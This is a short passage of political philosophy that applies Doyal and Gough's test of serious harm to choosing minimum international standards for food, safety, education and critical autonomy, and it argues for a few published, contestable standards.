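Evidence of harm can narrow the choice of target. Doyal and Gough's test of serious harm supports minimum standards for food, physical safety and basic education. It gives weaker support to a minimum standard for critical autonomy, the ability to question one's culture and leave it, and the main disagreement is likely to be about this standard.

A reasonable compromise would be to set only a few minimum standards, publish the evidence for each, and let people from any country challenge them. Some people would still object, but the standards can't depend on everyone's consent, because those most opposed to a minimum for schooling may include the people who take girls out of school.
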